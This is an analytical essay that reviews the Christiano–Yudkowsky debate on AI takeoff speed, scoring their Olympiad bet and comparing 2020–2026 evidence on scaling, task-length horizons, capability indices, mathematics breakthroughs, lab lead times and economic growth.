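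In November 2021 Christiano and Yudkowsky considered machine translation as a subject for a bet. Yudkowsky asked whether he could hire an artist in 2024 who spoke no English and talk to them almost seamlessly through a translation program. Christiano's median forecast was a program that translated about as well as an above-average bilingual person typing as fast as they could. Yudkowsky also thought this was within reach, and neither expected it to make anyone much money. Christiano was somewhat more confident that the best product would come from Google's ordinary research. He asked why a new idea from outside the mainstream should have a 50% chance of winning the race to transformative AI but less than a 10% chance of beating Google at translation. Yudkowsky wasn't sure that this was where they disagreed.

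Christiano offered to bet on almost anything in machine learning and expected to win on average. Yudkowsky had few confident forecasts, but he listed three things that seemed more likely on Christiano's view than on his own: fairly ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, $10 trillion spent on training one model, and the world economy doubling within a four-year period before the world ends. Christiano didn't expect many such programmers, and he expected the $10 trillion model only after people had already faced the main danger from AI. He was happy to bet on growth, but Yudkowsky would have little time to collect if he won, because he could win only once the world was too close to its end for four more years of progress.

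### EfficientZero

On 3 November 2021, Yudkowsky thought he had found a result that Christiano's view ruled out. *Mastering Atari Games with Limited Data* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2021) presented EfficientZero, a program that learns to play Atari games from the screen image. With two hours of play, it reached a mean of 194% of human performance across the games and a median of 109%. DQN, an earlier DeepMind program, had reached a mean of 220% and a median of 96% with 500 times as much data.

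EfficientZero modified DeepMind's MuZero, which learns to predict the consequences of its moves and then searches ahead for good ones. MuZero learned its predictions from a few signals, such as the rewards in the game. EfficientZero also learned to predict its own internal description of the next screen, which gave it hundreds of numbers to learn from at every step. Second, it predicted the total reward over several steps instead of the exact timing of each reward. In Pong, for example, it is much easier to predict that a motionless player will soon miss the ball than to predict the exact frame when it happens. The third change corrected for some of the training data coming from older versions of the program, which played differently.

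Yudkowsky wrote that EfficientZero's result, if true, was "straight-up falsifying Paul's view" as applied to current AI. He considered programs like it the closest thing to a path to AGI and believed DeepMind had put substantial effort into MuZero. EfficientZero's scores were about 2.7 times the previous best, but he thought the important question was how much more data MuZero would need to match them. Gwern guessed about four times as much.

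Christiano suspected the true figure was higher, but he didn't find even a fourfold gain very surprising. He guessed the best programs had become four times as efficient two years earlier and twice as efficient the year after that. On those figures, efficiency had risen 32-fold in three years, and EfficientZero contributed two of the five doublings.

He also thought few people had been trying to set a record for learning from so little play. The previous record belonged to SPR, a program from a smaller academic group, rather than to MuZero. SPR made more detailed predictions than MuZero but didn't search ahead. Combining the two methods was an obvious improvement for anyone willing to rebuild MuZero. Christiano said the result would have surprised him more if DeepMind had already made a similar effort and failed, in which case he might have given a new team only a 10–20% chance of making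 big progress.

Yudkowsky repeated that AGI might come out of a similarly neglected line of research. Ngo suggested a sharper version of the objection, which was that DeepMind presumably saw Atari games and learning from less data as steps towards AGI, so if it had neglected this problem, that counted against the idea that companies work hard on whatever leads to AGI. Christiano doubted that DeepMind cared much about learning Atari in two hours. He thought the problem was at least a thousand times more neglected than anything close to transformative AI would be.

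Christiano's answer convincingly explains EfficientZero, because a small, neglected field can easily improve fourfold in a year. But he and Yudkowsky judged the field's neglect only after seeing the result, and neither had given odds beforehand. Christiano complained that isolated surprises prove little unless someone also counts the new programs that made only modest progress. He wanted forecasts made in advance, and they agreed on one later that month.

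### The Olympiad bet

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is an annual contest for school students in which about 8% of contestants win gold. Researchers had proposed the IMO Grand Challenge, which is to build an AI that can win gold under contest conditions. Forecasters on Metaculus gave this about an 8% chance of happening by 2025. When Yudkowsky learned of their estimate, he doubled it to about 16%.

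Christiano set out the terms of the bet in early 2022, in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer*. The main question was whether an "AI made before the IMO is able to get a gold" in 2022, 2023, 2024 or 2025, under the Grand Challenge's time limits and other rules. Christiano put the probability below 8%, and Yudkowsky put it above 16%. Christiano later said he would treat Yudkowsky's forecast as exactly 16%, since Yudkowsky hadn't raised it.

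Christiano also gave a 4% chance that in one of those years "an AI built before the IMO is able to solve the single hardest problem". He counted number 6 as the hardest problem unless it was geometry, or it was algebra and number 3 was combinatorics, in which case he counted number 3. Yudkowsky gave no probability for this claim. A bronze or silver medal would count for neither man, and Christiano thought the chance of one was perhaps 20%, much higher than the chance of gold.

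Christiano gave gold the higher probability because an AI could win it without solving the hardest problems. Four correct solutions are enough in some years, and certain types of problem are much easier for computers than for people. A commenter who had served on the jury of a similar competition thought the gap between the two probabilities should be wider. At the 2015 Olympiad, for example, a specialised program might have scored 35 points while being nowhere near solving problem 6.

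The bet's deadline was earlier than the one Yudkowsky had originally given. He had spoken of "the technical capability existing by end of 2025", while the bet required an AI built before that summer's contest. An AI that first reached gold standard in the autumn would have satisfied his wording but not the bet's. Christiano called this the largest point of confusion in comments on the prediction market *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*.

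DeepMind came close in 2024, when its systems solved four of the six problems and scored 28 points, a silver-medal result, but they needed two to three days of computation and experts to translate the problems into a formal language. In July 2025, Luong and Lockhart (2025) announced in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that a version of Google's Gemini model had solved five problems and scored 35 points. It worked in ordinary language and within the 4.5-hour time limit, and the Olympiad's own coordinators graded its answers. The minimum score for gold was 35, according to Notebookcheck's *Google DeepMind's Gemini earns gold at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad*. Willison (2025) reported in a blog post about Google's announcement that OpenAI's model also scored 35. Both models failed only on problem 6.

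Gemini therefore met the bet's requirements for the medal, the year and the time limit. Google's announcement gives no date for the system's completion, but Christiano agreed that the market should resolve to "yes". The Grand Challenge also required developers to release their AI as open source before the contest, which Google hadn't done. Yudkowsky had objected to that rule in 2021 and said his forecast was about whether the technical ability existed. The July results didn't meet the wording of Christiano's second claim, because neither model solved Problem 6. It was a combinatorics problem that year, so it counted as the hardest under his rule.

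### What one bet is worth

An observer can score the bet by comparing the probabilities that each man gave to what happened. Yudkowsky gave gold 16% and Christiano gave it 8%, so the result was twice as likely on Yudkowsky's forecast:

new odds = old odds × (16% / 8%) = old odds × 2

Someone who had thought the two views equally likely would now give Yudkowsky's a probability of about 67%, and someone who had favoured Christiano's by four to one would now favour it by two to one. In both cases the odds on Yudkowsky's view double, which forecasters call one bit of evidence.

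If no AI had won gold, the odds would have shifted in Christiano's favour by a factor of 92/84, or about 1.10. That is roughly an eighth of a bit of evidence, enough to move an observer from 50% to 52%. He would have needed about eight such wins to cancel one loss. Even if his 8% was exactly right, he would gain only about 0.04 bits per bet on average, so he would need around 25 independent bets like this one to gain one bit.

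Doubling the odds is also too much if the question is who is right about takeoff. Both men had thought about the Olympiad for a few hours at most, and their forecasts didn't follow closely from their larger theories. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the forecasts reflected those theories, and that otherwise both theories gave gold the same 12% chance. The result then favours Yudkowsky by 13 to 11, which moves an undecided observer from 50% to 54% confidence in his theory. One commenter argued for an even smaller change, multiplying the odds by about 1.05. Christiano agreed that it would be reasonable not to update much.

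Christiano had other reasons for caution. Few people had been working on automated theorem proving, so he didn't expect steady progress there and had hardly any trend to extend. He and Yudkowsky were also optimistic about similar methods. Another commenter thought most people in deep learning would have put the chance of gold above 16%. Christiano said this made him uneasy, because he would have preferred Yudkowsky to be the one taking the unusual position. If many researchers expected gold for reasons unrelated to foom, Yudkowsky's win is weaker evidence for his theory.

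Yet Christiano had also written in 2022 that a gold medal might raise his probability of a hard takeoff from 30% to 50%, which multiplies the odds by 2.3, slightly more than the simple scoring does. He thought a win would suggest that progress depends more on engineering effort and on what people choose to work on than on slow, smooth scaling. The way the win came about fits his view better than its date does, since two large companies reached gold at the same time and DeepMind had won silver the year before.

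### Who predicted better?

The argument over the two men's records resumed later in 2025. Yudkowsky had once drawn a scale of intelligence that put the village idiot and Einstein at almost the same point. After someone on X called the scale completely wrong, Yudkowsky wrote that he had underestimated the distance between them, partly out of youthful idealism. He added that he had won one of the few clear bets on the matter, and that AI had covered the distance in less than 7% of its 75-year history (about five years).

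Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, started a discussion of this reply on LessWrong. He had long considered the scale the most obvious example of Yudkowsky's circle being wrong. Another participant objected that the scale was meant to show how much room there is above Einstein, which recent AI doesn't test. Shlegeris conceded the point, but Yudkowsky told him he didn't need to, acknowledging that he himself had been wrong about how long AI would take to get from seeming like a village idiot to seeming like Einstein.

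Others disagreed about how much this mattered. One argued that language models reach roughly human level quickly because they learn from human writing, and then improve more slowly because examples of brilliant thinking are scarce. If so, their pace is weak evidence of how fast an AI that learns in some other way would improve. This argument could save the original claim, but only by limiting it to a kind of AI that nobody has built.

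One participant reread part of the 2021 debate and judged that Christiano looked "mildly better". Christiano had predicted more investment, revenue and economic impact before AGI, and smoother improvement in coding. But Yudkowsky had won the Olympiad bet, and Christiano had been wrong about Nvidia. The participant found the rest hard to score because Yudkowsky had mostly avoided confident predictions. In a similar exchange, someone argued that the small economic effect of such capable models favoured Yudkowsky. Another replied that AI companies' revenue was already about 0.4% of American GDP, probably more than Yudkowsky would have expected.

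In 2026 another LessWrong writer reassessed *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky's 2022 list of 43 reasons to expect AGI to kill everyone, along with Christiano's reply to it. The writer was more impressed by Christiano. Christiano had expected developers to train AI on many short tasks, and AI to speed up research by working closely with people before it could do whole projects alone. Yudkowsky often warned about "powerful" AI without saying how powerful, so his warnings were hard to check against existing models. Yudkowsky has compared this kind of forecasting to knowing where a rocket will land without knowing its path. The writer answered that other people had predicted much of the path, so they might understand rockets better.

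Some readers thought this went too far. One pointed out that Christiano had made mistakes too, including the Olympiad forecast, and had since become less confident of a slow takeoff. Another said that trusting MIRI's earlier writing would have led to bad predictions, because it seemed to describe an AI that improved itself within days or months before anything comparable existed. People now said that this had only ever been one possibility. A third was not surprised that AI research had produced no sudden jump yet, since people still had to supervise most of the work.

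Both men expected fairly ordinary progress before takeoff, so several years of it provide little evidence for one view over the other. In the 2025 discussion, one participant argued that takeoff by Christiano's definition hadn't started, because world output had shown no sign of doubling in four years. Another thought it had already begun, since AI was making programmers and mathematicians more productive. The first replied that if takeoff was under way when AI had changed the world so little, it was the kind Christiano would call fast.

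## 2020–2026: Did capabilities grow smoothly?

When Yudkowsky and Christiano argued in 2021 about whether AI improves smoothly, they had little evidence beyond board games and a few language models. Researchers have since tested hundreds of models. On most general measures, the results look more like what Christiano expected, but AI's ability in mathematics improved faster in 2026 than almost anyone had forecast.

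### Smooth loss, uneven skills

In January 2020 Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and colleagues at OpenAI published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*. A language model learns by predicting the next word in a text, and its "loss" measures how badly it predicts. The team trained models of many sizes and found that loss fell along a simple curve as the computing power used in training, *C*, went up:

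loss ∝ *C*^(−0.05)

Ten times the computing power cuts the loss by about 11%, regardless of the starting amount. Some of the paper's trends held over a range of more than ten-million-fold.

When OpenAI trained GPT-3 later that year, it tested whether the curve would continue. Loss stayed close to the prediction for another hundredfold increase in computing power, but particular skills improved much less regularly. The second-largest version of GPT-3 got two-digit additions right about half the time and three-digit additions less than 10% of the time. The largest version, about 13 times the size, got all the two-digit additions right and 80% of the three-digit ones. The loss curve did not indicate that arithmetic would improve so sharply at that size, which was Gwern's complaint in the 2021 debate.

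In 2022, Jason Wei, Yi Tay and colleagues collected dozens of such cases in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*. They called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller models don't, so it can't be predicted by extrapolating the smaller models' results. On an exam covering 57 subjects, for example, models trained with up to about 10^22 operations did no better than guessing, while models trained with 30 to 50 times as many did far better. If dangerous abilities emerge this way, tests on one model may not show that the next will have them.

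In 2023 Rylan Schaeffer, Brando Miranda and Sanmi Koyejo of Stanford replied with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* In one large collection of tests, more than 92% of the supposedly emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gave credit for a nearly correct answer. When the researchers scored GPT-3's arithmetic by how far each answer was from the right one, the improvement became gradual. They also made abilities appear to emerge in image-recognition networks by choosing a strict enough scoring rule.

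Suppose a task has 100 steps, any mistake ruins it, and mistakes are independent. A system that gets each step right with probability *p* finishes the task with probability *p*^100. Suppose also that the error rate per step halves every year.

| Year | Error rate per step | Success on a 10-step task | Success on a 100-step task | Task length with 50% success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8% | 43% | 0.02% | 8 steps |
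| 2 | 4% | 66% | 2% | 17 steps |
| 3 | 2% | 82% | 13% | 34 steps |
| 4 | 1% | 90% | 37% | 69 steps |
| 5 | 0.5% | 95% | 61% | 138 steps |

Someone who tested only the 100-step task would see almost nothing for two years and then a rapid rise, while the last column doubles every year. The example is too simple, because real systems can notice and repair their mistakes. But it shows why a measure based on task length can give earlier warning than a pass mark on one hard task.

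The Stanford reply is good evidence that models acquire many skills gradually. Their usefulness can still jump, because an accountant can't use a sum that is nearly right. Forecasters also need to know in advance which gradual measure to watch. OpenAI did this in one case in 2023, when it used models trained with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's computing power to predict GPT-4's success rate on a set of programming problems. It reported that some other abilities were still hard to predict.

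### How long a task can AI finish?

The best-known measure of task length comes from METR, the nonprofit formerly called ARC Evals. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), its researchers defined a model's 50% time horizon as the time people typically take over tasks that the model completes half the time. The current test has 228 tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt them and averages the times of those who succeed. The model then gets six attempts at each task, and METR fits a curve to the results:

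log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* − *b* log₂(*t*)

Here *p* is the model's chance of success and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The number *a* reflects the model's ability, and *b* reflects how quickly its success falls as tasks get longer. Setting *p* to one half gives a horizon of 2^(*a*/*b*). GPT-4's horizon was about 4 minutes. Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025, had a horizon of about 5 hours and 20 minutes.

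Models are usually several times faster than people at tasks they can do, so a horizon of two hours doesn't mean that a model works for two hours. The model's chance of success also varies among two-hour tasks, rather than being 50% on each. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of the tasks near its horizon, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

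When METR (2026) enlarged its set of tasks from 170 to 228 in January, it recalculated how quickly the horizon doubles.

| Period | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| 2019–2025 | 196 days | 196 days |
| Since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

A doubling time of 196 days means growth of about 3.6-fold a year, and one of 89 days means about 17-fold. Progress therefore sped up a great deal, though how much depends on the tasks used to measure it. The new task set made the trend steeper by lowering the estimates for old models and raising them for recent ones.

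Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had thought developers might reach a horizon of 8 hours by August 2025 by greatly expanding reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), he found that progress had been perhaps 50% faster than the historical rate, with no very large jumps, even though companies had expanded reinforcement learning in this way and trained several models much bigger than GPT-4.

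The largest apparent step came in February 2026, when Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours, two and a half months after Opus 4.5 reached about 5. At the long-run rate, that increase would have taken eight months, so the new model was between five and six months early. This is far below the ten years that AI Impacts required for even a moderate discontinuity, though a few months can matter a lot in such a fast-moving field. The 12-hour estimate is also very uncertain, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*).

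### Problems with the yardstick

Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's data without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. They found that tasks taking people 30 minutes were barely harder for AI than tasks taking 2 minutes. Raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

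This could explain part of the speed-up. GPT-4o's horizon was about 6 minutes in May 2024, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet's was about an hour nine months later, so models crossed most of the easy stretch in 2024 and early 2025. But it can't explain all of the speed-up, because the horizon still doubled about every 113 days between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.5. Nguyen and Fithian didn't dispute the exponential growth itself.

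The human times are uncertain too, since METR estimated them for tasks with few or no successful human attempts. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026), the LessWrong writer ErnestScribbler carried this uncertainty through the whole calculation. Individual horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling times never moved by more than 10%. An error that makes every task look twice as long shifts the whole curve up without changing its slope. The slope would change if METR had hired better people for the harder tasks, but ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether it had.

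By 2026 the tasks were also becoming too easy. Only 31 of the 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. In May it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported that the abilities relevant to AI research were also getting harder to measure.

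METR's November update added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to a report in The Information, cited in Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026), GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the time horizon was doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Models did less well on work that required judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes a test in which models designed new AI evaluations, and METR's staff found none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

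### A general index

Most AI tests last only one to three years before the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many tests into the Epoch Capabilities Index. When the same models have taken two tests, Epoch can estimate how much harder one test is than the other and place both on a single scale. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch fixed the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150.

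Scores on the index have risen faster among reasoning models, which are trained with reinforcement learning to work through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI found that the best score rose by about 6 points a year among ordinary language models from March 2023 to February 2025, and has risen by about 14 points a year among reasoning models since September 2024.

Reasoning models are a good test of Soares's idea that progress comes from new kinds of system with steeper curves. OpenAI's o1 scored about 143 in December 2024, when the trend for ordinary models was at about 134. Ordinary models would have taken around 16 months to improve by that much. Soares was right that a new method could bring both a jump and faster improvement afterwards. But the jump was small by historical standards, and it didn't put OpenAI far ahead of its competitors. The Chinese company DeepSeek had a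 reasoning model that scored 140 the following month.

The newest data may show another change. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported in November that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174. Epoch's trend predicted about 168 for that date, with a 90% chance that the next leading model would score between about 164 and 174. Fable 5.2 was at the top of that range and reached its score about five months earlier than the trend predicted. The record was 162 in June, so it rose about twice as fast as usual over those five months. This could be the start of a steeper trend or just an unusually good model.

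The faster pace may also not apply to everything AI does. In an April 2026 report, Epoch AI found an acceleration on three measures, all focused heavily on programming and mathematics. These subjects are well suited to reinforcement learning because computers can check the answers automatically.

Performance on office work supports that caution. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including the two at the top of the index, on tasks from Epoch's own work. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a stronger claim using data that OpenAI and Google published about work inside the companies. An extrapolation from the index gave September's best models an 80% time horizon of almost 27 hours, while Naam's figures from the company data were about 12 minutes for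 OpenAI and 9 for Google. However, an 80% horizon is very sensitive to bad tasks, because no model can reach 80% at a given length if more than a fifth of the requests are impossible as written. Naam's comparison is good evidence that METR's horizons don't carry over directly to everyday work, but the size of the gap is doubtful.

*General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* raises the more basic objection that nobody knows whether a rise from 130 to 140 on an AI index is as large an improvement as a rise from 160 to 170. On a thermometer, each extra degree Celsius is the same amount of warmth. An AI index can still rank models, but it can't show by itself that ability grew steadily, because stretching part of the scale would turn a straight line into a curve.

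### Mathematics in 2026

Mathematics shows how much a general index can miss. In a December 2024 survey, more than a thousand AI researchers gave a median date of about 2054 for AI solving an unsolved mathematical problem like the Millennium Prize problems, which each carry a $1 million reward. In September 2026 AI seems to have solved one of these, on the Navier–Stokes equations for fluid flow, though formal validation could take several years. By October it had solved hundreds of other open problems, according to Benjamin Todd, co-founder of the careers charity 80,000 Hours (*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026). Todd had put the chance of a result like the Millennium one by the end of 2027 at 7%.

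The Epoch index showed nothing unusual. At the start of September, the record score was 162, about 3 points below the trend. The comparison is imperfect because the index covers only models that Epoch can test, which may not include the ones that solved the problems. But any index that combines many subjects will dilute a large gain in one. If ten subjects counted equally, and mathematics gained 50 points while the other nine gained 10 each, the average would rise by only 14.

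FrontierMath, a measure closer to the subject, gave more warning. It is a collection of very hard problems whose setters know the answers. The best AI score was 40% at the end of 2025 and 94% by September 2026. AI had also won gold at the Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, which decided Yudkowsky and Christiano's bet. But the number of important open problems solved by AI stayed close to zero until models could do things that mathematicians hadn't managed, then rose sharply. The record for crossing the Atlantic had jumped similarly when aeroplanes first managed the distance.

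This is awkward for the gradualist view, even though the underlying skill improved publicly for at least a year. Christiano had expected people to see a valuable ability coming and prepare for it. Mathematicians and AI researchers could see the FrontierMath and Olympiad results, but most still didn't expect what happened. Todd had thought there might be a wide gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas, which was reasonable in 2025.

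The case of mathematics gives less support to a sudden takeoff, because proofs are unusually easy to check and a wrong one wastes little more than computing time. A choice of research direction takes months or years to prove right or wrong, and METR's tests suggest that models are still weak at such judgements. AI research could change as abruptly as mathematics did if it depends mainly on results that a computer can check quickly, but mathematics is a poor guide if the research depends more on judgement.

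### Most forecasts were too slow

In October 2026 Todd compared AI forecasts with actual progress over the previous 18 months. The general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records at predicting world events, had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had also underestimated it, but by less. The heads of AI companies had been somewhat too optimistic. Todd found that what they promised within six months usually arrived in six to 18 months.

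Some of the errors were large. Todd had forecast a best score of 23% by the end of 2026 on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test. That was well above what most others expected, but AI had already reached 53% by the end of 2025. Most forecasters expected METR's 80% horizon to reach three hours by the end of 2026, but it did so in April. Superforecasters thought OpenAI and Anthropic would together be earning $90 billion a year by the end of 2026, but they passed $100 billion in July. Forecasters were right that AI wouldn't yet have much effect on GDP or employment.

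Todd scored a limited set of questions, including his own forecasts, but others found the same pattern. In January 2026 Cotra forecast a 50% horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she thought that was much too low and guessed more than 100 hours. In April Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead shortened their estimates of the horizon's doubling time from 5.5 months to between 4 and 4.5 (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026), partly because new models had stayed on the faster trend that began in 2024.

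Progress can surprise forecasters without being discontinuous. Todd attributed his early mistakes mostly to uncertainty about whether the faster trend would last. He had often put his forecast halfway between the old trend and the new one, and extending the new one would have been more accurate. This supports Christiano's trust in trend lines, but only for a forecaster who picked the right starting year. Yudkowsky had complained in 2021 that such choices are easy only in hindsight. In early 2025 forecasters had two plausible trends to choose between, and for mathematical research they had hardly any trend to extend.

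### Past human level

The measurements since 2020 are strong evidence that larger models and one important new training method didn't produce a general leap worth many years of progress, but they don't settle how fast a takeoff would be. If the 50% horizon was 12 hours in February 2026, it needs a little over seven more doublings to reach 2,000 hours, about a year of full-time work. It would get there in late 2027 at 89 days per doubling, or in early 2030 at 196 days. Growth is smooth at either rate, and each rate fits METR's data from a different period.

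The trend could also change once AI does much of the research. METR found that an ordinary exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity in a finite time. But people were still doing nearly all the research in those years, so the data contain little sign of what strong feedback would look like. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI.

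Human working time may not be a useful measure for much longer. Cotra points out that a one-hour task, such as fixing a bug, is almost impossible to divide among several people, whereas teams routinely divide up a project that would take one person a year. If every large project is a collection of shorter tasks, AI systems that can reliably do 80-hour tasks might manage projects of any size by delegating to one another. Their effective horizon would then go from two weeks to many years with no sudden improvement in the models. Cotra thinks this probably won't fully work, because dividing a six-month project cleanly might itself take two months, but she says it might work surprisingly well for many software projects.

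## 2020–2026: Concentration of AI development and economic output

Hanson and Yudkowsky had argued about who would control the strongest AI systems, and Christiano had tried to predict how much those systems would change the economy. Capability curves don't answer either question. By December 2026, several groups had measured how far ahead the leading developers were, while economic growth still looked ordinary.

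### Leaders and followers

A handful of companies dominate the training of advanced models in the United States. *Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy*, a Federal Reserve staff paper by Carollo, Crane and colleagues (2026), lists OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and SpaceX, which owns xAI. None has held the lead for long in recent years. GPT-4 had the top score on the Epoch Capabilities Index for about a year. After Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024, the lead changed 17 times, and the median leading model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year*. In some of these changes, a company overtook its own model. Globaia, which charts Epoch's data, counts 12 changes from one company to another since GPT-4.

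The time other developers take to catch up is a better test of how close the companies are than how often the leader changes, because leaders also change more often when everyone releases models more often. The best data on catch-up time concern open-weight models, which anyone can download and run.

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured each open-weight model's lag from the date a publicly available closed model first reached its score. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, and Claude Fable 5.1 had reached its score 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Willison (2026), in *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro*, reported that Kimi came second to Claude Opus 5.5 on a related index in October, ahead of GPT-6 Astra and Gemini 4 Argon.

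Other measurements give longer lags. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts the average lag at about 3 months in October 2025 and 4 months in early 2026, but the cybersecurity lag at 6 to 7 months in October 2026. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), puts the cybersecurity lag at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 through most of 2025. The measured lag also depends on the choice of test. In *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison using 17 tests, open models were 4 to 6 months behind on public tests and 8 to 10 months behind on private ones. Developers can train on public test questions, deliberately or by accident, so public scores probably understate the lag.

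These figures are also backward-looking, since they measure how long ago the leader was at the follower's present level. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, scaling01 distinguishes this from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's present level, which can be very different. The four-month lag that Epoch AI found in early 2026 corresponded to an average gap of 8 points on its index. At the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year, gaining 8 points takes about seven months.

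The real leads are probably longer, because companies use models before they release them. Bogaart and colleagues describe how Anthropic's partners were finding software bugs with Claude Mythos Preview before its public release. If a company keeps a model private for three months and a rival matches it three months after release, the rival is six months behind. Companies also keep their methods secret. OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4 gave no details of the model's size, hardware or training data.

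Secrecy slows imitators but hasn't stopped them. They can hire a leading lab's staff or train on its models' answers, a method called distillation. Uren (June 2026) argued in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot* that open-weight models had caught up enough to make restrictions on Anthropic's Mythos model pointless. Epoch's October figure suggests that such restrictions still delay imitators by about half a year.

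Money may protect the leaders better than secrecy does. Training one leading model can take tens of thousands of specialised chips in a single data centre, and few organisations can pay for that. The leaders also have the most customers, and Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) suggests that they could pull ahead by training continuously on their feedback. Copying a model's abilities is evidently much easier than winning over its customers. Carollo and colleagues cite a poll from March 2026 in which fewer than 6% of American consumers who used AI used open models.

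### The 2008 claims about locality

Hanson was right that a capable machine would need an enormous amount of content. Language models learn from a vast amount of text written by people, and developers can collect much of the same text from the web, so no company owns the main source of content. Yudkowsky was right that entering facts by hand, as Lenat's team did for Cyc, was hopeless. Language models acquire their content through general learning algorithms, and developers increasingly also train them on problems whose answers a computer can check, which is closer to how AlphaGo Zero learned.

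Yudkowsky's predictions about architecture held up better. Developers train one general kind of neural network, the transformer, on language, code, mathematics and pictures, and a better training method can improve many abilities at once. Hanson had expected developers to improve thousands of modules separately.

But this common design undermines another of Yudkowsky's arguments, that AI projects had so little in common that one project's discovery might be useless to the next. A discovery at one leading company now has a good chance of working in its rivals' similar systems. Hanson had guessed that the first project to emulate a brain would be at most about a year ahead, and the measured leads in language models are shorter than that.

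The small number of leading companies fits Yudkowsky's picture better than Hanson's economy of many traders. Unlike a team in a basement, though, these companies buy chips, raise money from investors and sell to the public, as Hanson said successful projects would have to. Yudkowsky and Hanson disagreed most about the possibility of an AI going without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. This is now hard to imagine, because AI already has a great deal of influence and is widely watched. A sudden jump from today's level is still possible.

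Short leads are also weaker evidence against a local takeoff than they seem. Kokotajlo estimated that a lead of 0.3 to 3 years could be decisive if history moved 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of three to ten months partly overlaps with that range. It is far from decisive now mainly because the rest of the world hasn't sped up that much. Hanson has been right about how quickly ideas spread while people do most of the research, but Yudkowsky's main claim was about an AI that makes most of its own improvements.

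### Revenue, investment and growth

OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue passed $100 billion a year in July 2026, which is about 0.3% of American output and less than 0.1% of the world's. If that revenue tripled in a year, the increase would equal only about 0.6% of American output. Ordinary economic growth is therefore weak evidence that AI will never have a large effect.

Bogaart and colleagues reported in June 2026 that capital spending by the largest cloud companies had quadrupled since GPT-4's release, as Epoch had projected. This growth of more than 50% a year fits Christiano's expectation of heavy, steadily rising investment. He had said that a tenfold rise in AI spending within one year would move him towards Yudkowsky's view. According to the IMF's *AI Can Lift Global Growth* (2026), American investment in information-processing equipment and software was 16.5% higher in the third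 quarter of 2025 than a year earlier, and GDP would have been markedly weaker without AI.

This spending shows that companies are building data centres, but not that AI has made other work more productive. Carollo and colleagues found that AI had only small effects on overall productivity, and they think the recent rise in productivity mostly began before generative AI spread. *AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed American executives, found that AI use was widespread but shallow, and that measured gains were smaller than executives perceived. American output grew by about 2.5% a year over the three years to mid-2026, according to a San Francisco Fed report summarised in IP Carrier's *U.S. Productivity is Rising, but AI Doesn't Seem the Reason* (2026).

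Christiano's test for a slow takeoff, a four-year doubling of world output before the first one-year doubling, needs much faster growth than that.

| Yearly growth | Increase over four years | Years to double |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% (recent American growth) | 10% | 28 |
| 3% (roughly the world's growth) | 13% | 23 |
| 15% | 75% | 5 |
| 19% (Christiano's four-year doubling) | 100% | 4 |
| 100% (Christiano's one-year doubling) | 1,500% | 1 |

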